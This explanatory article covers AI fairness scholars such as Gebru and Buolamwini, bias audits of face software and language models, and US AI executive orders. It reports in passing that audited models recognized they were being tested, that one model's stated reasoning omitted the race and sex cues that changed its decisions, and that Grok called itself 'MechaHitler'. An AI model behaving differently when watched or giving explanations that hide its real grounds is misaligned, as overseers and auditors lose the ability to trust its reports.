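# AI fairness scholars against both the "woke AI" label and the priority of existential risk

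## The scholars, their institutions and the two camps they oppose

Fairness scholars are researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems treat social groups unequally. The best known include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini and the staff of two research bodies, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the AI Now Institute. They think AI's main dangers are discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies, and that both are already here. This puts them at odds with two groups. Since 2025 the US government has campaigned against "woke AI", critics' label for AI that they think puts progressive ideas about race and sex above accuracy. Many people in AI give priority to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

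Algorithmic bias, the scholars' original subject, means systematic differences between groups, such as by race or sex, in a system's errors or decisions. A face-recognition program that fails more often on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men is biased in this sense, even if its makers didn't intend it. Bias mitigation means changing data, training or outputs to reduce such differences. Under the related US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Much of the recent argument concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text to predict and produce language.

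### Gebru and Buolamwini

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, fled at 15 after war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and reached the United States as a refugee. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes how she then went to Stanford, designed audio circuits at Apple, and returned to Stanford for a doctorate. Her research there was on computer vision rather than fairness. She and her collaborators trained a system to identify 22 million cars in Google Street View pictures of 200 US cities, then compared the cars with census and crime records to see what they could infer about a street's residents from its vehicles.

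In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly predicted that Black people would reoffend more often than it did for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru began to wonder whether the crime data in her own project reflected biased policing. Around the same time, she met Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people, and began advising her on how to publish the results. Their 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, made them both prominent.

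Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for equitable and accountable technology. She wrote the bestseller *Unmasking AI* and appeared in the documentary *Coded Bias*. Gebru co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field, and joined Google in 2018 to lead its small Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

### The exit from Google

Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the best-known event in the field's history, and she and the company describe it differently. It began with "Stochastic Parrots", a survey paper on the risks of large language models. Colleagues at Google had been asking the Ethical AI team what to watch for in such models. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, for something to cite, and that Bender sent her an outline for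 a new paper the next day.

A week before Thanksgiving, a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google team's names off it by the day after the holiday. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's faults, but he had been told to read it to her and not to send it. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

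On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, as Simonite reported, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The second email, to an internal list for women at Google's main AI lab, accused the company of silencing marginalized people. In it she also told her colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, saying that nobody acted on them. Kacholia refused the terms the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the second email were not how Google expected a manager to behave.

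Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full alongside Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that it did not meet Google's standard. He said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models without the later research on efficiency, and bias without the recent work on mitigating it. He wrote that Gebru had then set conditions for staying, and that "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

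Gebru has always rejected that last sentence; on Reimagining the Internet she said she was "unequivocally fired". She also disputes the account of the review. She wrote in her email to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that for two months they had only asked her for updates. She told MIT Technology Review on December 14 that the paper had 128 citations and that the authors had sought comments from people likely to disagree with them. Dean conceded in his email that someone at Google had approved the submission.

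The two sides disagree about whether Gebru resigned or was fired, but they agree on much of what happened. Both describe an email in which she said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and both say she proposed to settle the date later. She had threatened to resign but had not yet done so when Kacholia ended her employment immediately, giving a disciplinary reason for the speed. "Fired" is therefore the better word, though Google was still calling it a resignation six months later. The cause is harder to establish. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) reports that Google fired her for writing the paper, but in December 2020 Gebru herself doubted that the paper was the whole reason.

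By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against what they called "unprecedented research censorship". In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, for taking confidential documents and other breaches of its rules. She had been running a script on her work email to collect notes on incidents she thought were discriminatory. Google also made some concessions. According to NDTV, it began to grade executives on diversity goals, and Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

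### Why Gebru stopped trusting self-regulation

Gebru had believed in reform from the inside. She told the Ford Foundation (2023) that she saw her job at Google as alerting researchers and the public to the harms of AI systems, and that she was doing that job when the company dismissed her. Her team had grown to about 12 people, and she thought they were "inching forward". After her dismissal, she told MIT Technology Review that she could not understand how anyone still expected technology companies to regulate themselves on ethics or diversity. She said they had not behaved well so far and she did not expect them to start.

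Gebru was drawing on two years of disputes at Google, including earlier cases in which, she said, the company had watered down research results, as well as on its treatment of one paper, which alone would be weak evidence about an industry. She did not say that ethics researchers should leave companies. She wanted whistleblower and labor protection for those who stay, outside oversight of their employers, and more research funded by neither companies nor the military. She thought that without such protection, an ethics team serves as what Mitchell called a "fig leaf".

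In Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (March 2022), Gebru made the more definite proposal that technology companies should have to prove their products cause no harm, as drug companies do. She said citizens had to prove the harm instead, and by the time anyone discussed regulation, the companies had moved on to something else.

Gebru has applied the same reasoning to the politics of 2026. Goodman (2026) recounted in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and a group of executives, including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed voluntary safety standards for AI at the White House on September 29. Two days later, Gebru described the industry's lobbying as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. She complained in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk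 Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that the companies want to police themselves to avoid having to answer under existing law.

### DAIR, AI Now and their allies

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 as the kind of independent body she had called for. Its staff are distributed across many places, on the theory that people who live with a technology's effects will ask better questions about it. In one early project, the research fellow Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, used satellite images to study how apartheid's segregation persists. DAIR's researchers also reserve the right to conclude that nobody should build a given system.

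Alex Hanna is DAIR's director of research. Hanna and Bender host a podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), on which they criticize claims about AI that they consider inflated. In an August 2026 episode, they discussed automation and the reasons employers such as Amazon, Google and Meta give for layoffs.

The AI Now Institute is a separate research organization that works mainly on policy. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West co-direct it, and Heidy Khlaaf is its chief AI scientist. It has also become a political organizer. In October 2026 it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani urged public officials to hold AI companies accountable.

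On September 30, 2026, the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm gave Gebru one of its four annual awards, often nicknamed the "alternative Nobel". Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honors her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and does not mention bias. Simon & Schuster's *Deep Unlearning* page lists February 16, 2027 as the US publication date of her book, which is part memoir and part manifesto. The book was titled *The View from Somewhere* when she sold it in 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru’s AI Clarion Call* (2024). Gebru thinks scientists should include their own standpoint in their work, and the earlier title was a reply to the ideal of leaving it out, known as the "view from nowhere".

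### The two camps

These ideas are far from those of the first camp, the officials and commentators who hold that developers have bent AI towards progressive ideology. They would say their complaint is about truth. People increasingly ask chatbots for facts, they argue, and a developer who tunes a model to favor approved opinions about race and sex makes it less reliable without asking the people who depend on it. On this view, much of what fairness scholars call bias mitigation adds bias. Trump gave the complaint official force with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (hereafter the July 2025 order), which concerns the language models that federal agencies buy.

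The second camp consists of researchers, executives and campaigners who put the risk of extinction or loss of control first. They reason that developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and that humanity might get no second chance after a failure. Many of them accept that discrimination by AI is real and serious, but rank it lower because a society can correct it later. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she met this reasoning in 2015, when she asked Musk why he feared AI more than climate change and he answered that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could.

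Heads of AI companies are the most visible members of this camp, but it also includes some of the companies' harshest critics. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, used to work at Google, as Gebru did. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026), he puts the chance of extinction through AI within a decade above 50% and wants a halt to the development of general-purpose AI, which would take away the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. An argument that warnings of extinction are a form of marketing does not fit Soares, though it may fit some executives.

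The two camps that the fairness scholars oppose are arguing about different questions. The first is concerned with what AI systems tell people, and the second with whether people can keep control of them. One person can hold both views, as Musk does. He shares the second camp's concern about control and has complained for years that other developers train their chatbots to be "woke". The scholars are therefore not at a midpoint between the camps, nor are they moderates on either question. They want more work on bias than the companies have done, and Gebru's demand that companies prove their products harmless is far stricter than the voluntary standards of September 2026. Her demand also reflects a distrust of the companies that is closer to Soares's position than to Amodei's.

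### Where the scholars differ

Buolamwini focuses most closely on measured bias and what a person can do about it. She made her name by testing commercial systems and publishing their error rates, and she tells airline passengers that they may refuse airport face scans, a right most do not know they have. But she said in PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) that more inclusive data would not be enough, because "accurate systems can be abused", and that people also have to ask which technologies they want at all.

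AI Now emphasizes corporate power. The staff media appearances listed on its *Press* page in autumn 2026 deal with monopolies, data centers, nurses' working conditions and the companies' influence on elections, and hardly at all with error rates. Kak spoke about the consolidation of power among technology companies and the costs the public bears for them. Her colleague Alli Finn said of companies, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," when discussing a proposed climate pledge on AI.

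Gebru works on both subjects. She still argues that models trained on the internet absorb the views of the people who dominate it, and she told Publishers Weekly that her book would oppose the use of technology for surveillance, warfare and the centralization of power. She also criticizes a group of beliefs that, she and the philosopher Émile Torres say, drive the pursuit of general AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for these beliefs. She told Duran that the billionaires say AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if they do not.

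Khlaaf rejects the same predictions on other grounds. According to AI Now's summary of her November 2026 comments to *WIRED*, she separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods. Her objection is about evidence, so a sufficiently good demonstration of the danger could in principle answer it. The same demonstration would answer only part of Gebru's objection, which is largely about who is making the prediction and what they stand to gain.

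## The evidence of discrimination they start from

The fairness scholars' best-known evidence is a test of face software from the spring of 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament and counted the mistakes, which they reported in *Gender Shades* (2018). The programs were Microsoft's, IBM's and the Chinese product Face++, and their only task was to label each face male or female.

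They needed new photographs because the existing test sets contained so few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru instead took official portraits from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments have many women. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin that doctors use to judge cancer risk. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The programs made these errors:

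| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised its program as 93.7% accurate, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the faces, accounted for 70% of its mistakes. The overall error is an average weighted by each group's share of the faces (0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3), and darker-skinned women contribute 4.4 of those 6.3 percentage points. With IJB-A's mix of faces and the same four error rates, Microsoft's overall error would be only about 2.2%, even though the program would still mislabel one darker-skinned woman in five.

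Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs explained the higher error rates on African faces by looking at the South African portraits separately. These had resolution comparable to the European ones and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's classifier still mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them, and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not prove that skin color itself caused the errors, and suggested that face shapes or styles of dress and hair missing from the training data might contribute. Their study tested labeling faces as male or female, whereas police use face recognition to identify people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on matching faces and found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

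When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had already released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had fallen too, so the companies had not achieved this by making results worse for everyone else. IBM still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, a smaller firm, which the first audit had left out. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively.

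This looks like evidence that public embarrassment works, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. It is stronger evidence that the failure was fixable and that the companies had neglected it. Fixing it could also create other problems. IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them, which supports Buolamwini's view that accuracy isn't enough.

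### From web text to biased models

The scholars' argument about language models relies more on reasoning and less on direct measurement. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that collecting more text from the web doesn't make a dataset more representative.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the web text used to train language models overrepresents some groups. Young people and people in rich countries are online more than others, and developers favor particular sites. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors in recent surveys. Harassment also drives some people off popular sites. The paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received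 death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Those who move to small blogs attract fewer links, so the programs that collect web pages are less likely to find their writing.

Then developers filter the text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages similar to those in GPT-2's training data. Another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech. But one of the words is "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter also removes pages that gay people write about their own lives, while keeping pages that others write about them in politer words.

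A model trained on the remaining text learns which words tend to go together, including patterns such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men. It reproduces these patterns in its own text, which people publish, and developers collect some of that text to train the next model. If a company uses the model to sort applications, the same associations can affect decisions without anyone seeing a biased sentence. None of this depends on whether language models understand anything, which is a separate dispute.

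Some of these steps have better support than others. Bender and colleagues infer from who uses the web that racist and misogynist views are more common in training data than in the population, but they do not measure those views directly. They have firmer evidence that models absorb associations, citing a study in which BERT, an early Google model, linked phrases about disabled people to more negative words. Their argument also fits a model trained only on web text better than the chatbots of 2026, which developers train further to behave in approved ways. This further training can suppress a learned bias, or overshoot and produce the opposite one.

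### Equal selection and equal errors

Whether a system discriminates can also depend on how discrimination is measured. *Gender Shades* left little room for dispute because each face had a correct label and a perfect program would have treated all four groups equally. Discrimination in hiring is harder to judge, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Sixty applicants from A and 30 from B are qualified, perhaps because fewer people in B could afford the training. A screening program selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones from each group. It therefore selects 48 + 4 = 52 people from A and 24 + 7 = 31 from B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 31/52, or 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate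 impact, the doctrine that federal policy has since turned against. The program fails this test even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

If the employer insists on selecting 52 people from each group, the program's error rates become unequal. Even if it finds all 30 qualified people in B, it must also select 22 of the 70 unqualified ones. That is 31% of them, compared with 10% in A. It would then reject none of the qualified people in B but still reject a fifth of those in A.

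Better software would not remove this conflict. Call the qualified share of a group (its base rate) *p*, the share of qualified people selected *t*, and the share of unqualified people selected *f*. The selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*t* − *f*),

which in the example is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, and a program with *t* equal to *f* can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones. A perfect program would select 60 people from A and 30 from B.

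There was a similar argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica objected that the program's error rates were unequal for Black and white defendants, and its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both tests.

The choice of measure is thus partly a moral choice about whether an employer should offset a gap in qualifications that it did not create. Fairness scholars often object to an earlier decision, about what counts as qualified, because the records may reflect past discrimination. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives a medical example in which developers used the cost of care as a proxy and so carried existing inequality into an algorithm's predictions.

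### Audits of language models in hiring

Most hiring audits avoid the conflict by sending the same résumé under different names. The candidates are then equally qualified, so a systematic gap is unfair on either measure. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, which is a selection ratio of 0.67, well below four-fifths.

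Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models act as employers. Each model answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that a 2022 field experiment found at large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex. These results suggest a shift away from favoring white names, but only one of the models dates from 2023.

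More realistic instructions can produce much larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a plain screening task, told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but it persisted when they cut those phrases.

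An employer who checked only the models' explanations would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its stated reasoning mentioned either. In the open models, whose inner workings they could edit, they reduced the gap to below 2.5 points by neutralizing the internal signals that tracked race and sex. The study used information technology résumés and mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so its 12-point figure is a reason for caution about prompts but can't serve as an estimate for actual hiring.

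The most recent of these audits found very little bias in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points on a shortlisting rate of 56%. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference.

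The models often recognized that they were being tested, which might explain why they showed no racial gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them side-by-side comparisons of identical candidates and asked what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, which cut that figure to 2%, and still detected no racial gap in the rankings. In hiring, their data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier study had reported, but in lending and triage they could have missed a penalty that large.

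Other hiring studies still find the older pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and tested six models that anyone can download. It reports that assertive, competitive wording lowered the models' scores for women, and that coded exclusionary wording lowered scores for non-white candidates by much more. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or sex, which is a cruder signal than a name.

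### Dialect, housing and medicine

Dialect is a subtler signal. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English. They measured the probability each model assigned to positive and negative adjectives for the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the educated variety, did better than standard American English in the tenant setting but worse as the relationship became closer. The models therefore responded to prestige as well as race. However, the study measured word probabilities rather than decisions, and the Nigerian sentences were written by a language model and checked by two native speakers.

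Abdullah and Orji built on a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were fairly complimentary about Black people when the text named their race and much harsher when only the dialect indicated it. Training on human feedback widened the difference. If that still holds, an audit that uses names may test only for the kind of bias that developers have already trained away.

Estate agents in the United States are legally barred from steering, which means directing buyers to different neighborhoods according to race. Staff at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, tested seven AI models for steering in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York (Samad, Lam and colleagues 2026, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*). They collected 20,160 data points from requests that either stated the buyer's race or left it out. When the request gave only the buyer's race,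 at least one model in every combination of city and racial group steered buyers toward areas with more people of their own group. Adding the buyer's preferences usually increased the number of models that did so. White buyers were consistently directed to whiter areas, while the results for Hispanic buyers varied between cities, sometimes in direction. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were already old when the study came out.

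Medical audits have found large differences too. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts and different social details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for rich patients. It is hard to say whom these differences favor, because an extra scan may save a life and an unnecessary invasive procedure may do harm.

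### Which way the bias runs

Bias in language models doesn't always run against disadvantaged groups. The reasoning in "Stochastic Parrots" predicts the white and male advantage that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, but not the reversal in later models or the gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found. Those gaps are also algorithmic bias, and a white man who misses an interview because of one has been treated unfairly.

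Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in web text and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible and would explain why models treat names evenly, or favor Black names, while still penalizing dialect. But the researchers did not compare the same model before and after that training, and the penalties for explicit labels in the job advertisement study don't fit the explanation well.

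The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models can treat groups differently in ways employers and applicants won't notice, and that which group they favor depends on the model, the prompt and how race or sex is signaled. The scholars still have reason to demand audits, but a company can't assume it knows beforehand which group needs protection.

None of these hiring audits followed real applicants through an employer's own screening, but court cases may provide evidence about that. Most of the largest US companies use Workday's screening software, and in June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

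## Their case against the "woke AI" label and the 2025 orders

Cases like the one against Workday depend on laws that Congress passed long ago, but presidents decide how hard federal agencies look for discrimination by AI. President Biden made this a priority in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 (hereafter the Biden order), the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He gave the housing secretary 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening programs that might break fair housing law, and the labor secretary a year to issue guidance on discrimination for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Biden also encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their underwriting models for disparities between groups. The order relied on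 existing discrimination law and gave tenants and job applicants no new right to sue.

### Biden's rules for the government's own AI

Biden was stricter with the government's own systems. In March 2024 his budget office sent agencies binding instructions, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They applied when an AI system's output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or their access to important services. By December 1, 2024, an agency using such a system had to:

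1. record whether it used data on race, age or other protected traits, or could use something else as a proxy for them;
2. test in real conditions whether its accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups;
3. reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity;
4. stop using it for decisions if the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination.

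Buolamwini and Gebru had used the same kind of group-by-group test in *Gender Shades*. The instructions did not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that seriously impeded critical operations.

The day after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive" in an interview for Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023). Her main reservation was about face recognition. She wanted a federal rule that nobody has to hand over face data to use a government service, with alternatives convenient enough to be a real choice. The Transportation Security Administration was planning face scans at more than 400 airports. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the order an "AI red-tape wish list". Buolamwini replied that car companies had not wanted seatbelts or traffic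 lights either.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the Biden order in the first week of his second term, along with Biden's orders on racial equity. The existential-risk camp lost too, because Biden had required developers to share test data and had listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), in which he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to review everything the government had done under the Biden order and gave the budget office 60 days to revise the 2024 instructions.

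The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, led a coalition that asked the administration in March to keep the safeguards. The coalition pointed out that a 2020 act of Congress, which no president can revoke, already required guidance on discriminatory impact and bias.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the new instructions, released on April 3, 2025, with Biden's. Friedler had contributed to Biden's version and so has a stake in the comparison, but the two were struck mainly by how much of it survived.

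| Requirement | 2024 instructions | April 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system and assess its impact before use | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using a system that breaks the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Let people appeal to a human reviewer | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a list of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Test for disparities between demographic groups | Yes | No, but watch for possible violations of civil rights law |
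| Notify people whom a decision harms | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out of AI decisions | Yes | No |

The new version omits the words "equity" and "bias." Friedler and Selbst concede that some of the cuts might be tidying, since the old version was repetitive and the document shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. But tidying can't explain the loss of the group-by-group test, which had no equivalent among the general requirements. Agencies must still make "appropriate mitigations" when they find a problem, but Friedler and Selbst think such a vague requirement lets officials do very little.

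The remaining duty covers only discrimination that is already illegal, so its scope depends heavily on what the government considers illegal. Later in April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, declaring that disparate impact "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this misstates current law. They also think the doctrine is much more important for AI than the ban on intentional discrimination. A hiring program has no intentions, and its developers seldom set out to exclude anyone. An executive order can't repeal the employment statute that contains the doctrine, so applicants can still bring their own cases. But they can't expect help from an administration that rejects the doctrine.

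### The order against "woke AI"

The White House's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns what language models tell people. In it, Trump wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) poses "an existential threat to reliable AI". He describes DEI very broadly. His description includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on either ground, which few people would defend, but also manipulating how groups are represented in a model's outputs and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

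Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgments, for example by publishing the model's standing instructions. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

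The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to do that.

The Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on December 11 and is milder. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test results, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

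### The order against state laws

Also in December 2025, Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes the order's complaint that the states were creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that was hardest on start-ups. In a statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, eight civil rights leaders objected that Trump had singled out state laws against algorithmic discrimination, told federal agencies to challenge state laws, and threatened to restrict states' broadband funding. Damon Hewitt, the committee's president, called the order "a virtual invitation to discrimination".

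The civil rights leaders also argued that only Congress can override state law. Congress had refused to do so earlier that year, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. They noted that Trump had asked his advisers to draft legislation, which he would have little reason to do if the order were enough. This is a good argument about the order's legal force. But the order could still work as a threat, because a state that needs the broadband money might weaken its law before any judge rules.

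### How the scholars and their allies responded

The AI Now Institute helped organize the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement that more than 90 organizations launched in July 2025, days before the "woke AI" order. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's DAIR both joined. Kak and Myers West of AI Now attacked the administration's own AI Action Plan, a broad strategy released on the same day as the order. They said that technology companies wanted to advance "AI that's used on us, not by us". Myers West told a reporter that the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires", in remarks that AI Now reposted. According to AI Now, Kak predicted on a press call that officials would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?"

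The coalition wanted good jobs, affordable energy, competition and safe online spaces for children, and it thought the people most affected by AI should be able to decide not to use some systems at all. None of these remarks is about whether chatbots are "woke", and the statement came too early to respond to the text of the July 2025 order. It is therefore better evidence of the scholars' opposition to Trump's AI policy in general than of their views on neutrality.

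Other groups attacked the label directly. On the day Trump signed the order, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organizations, said, "There is no such thing as woke AI," only AI that discriminates and AI that "actually works for real people". This is a good slogan, but it leaves out the cases where bias mitigation goes wrong.

### Whether a model can be neutral

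Salvaggio (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI Could Never Be ‘Woke’*. A language model repeats the most common biases in its training text unless developers intervene, and then they have to decide what to emphasize and what to remove. Companies then add a system prompt, standing instructions that affect every answer. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Salvaggio concludes that no AI system is unbiased and that a government demanding an unbiased one is imposing its own ideology. Gebru makes a similar objection to the "view from nowhere" in science.

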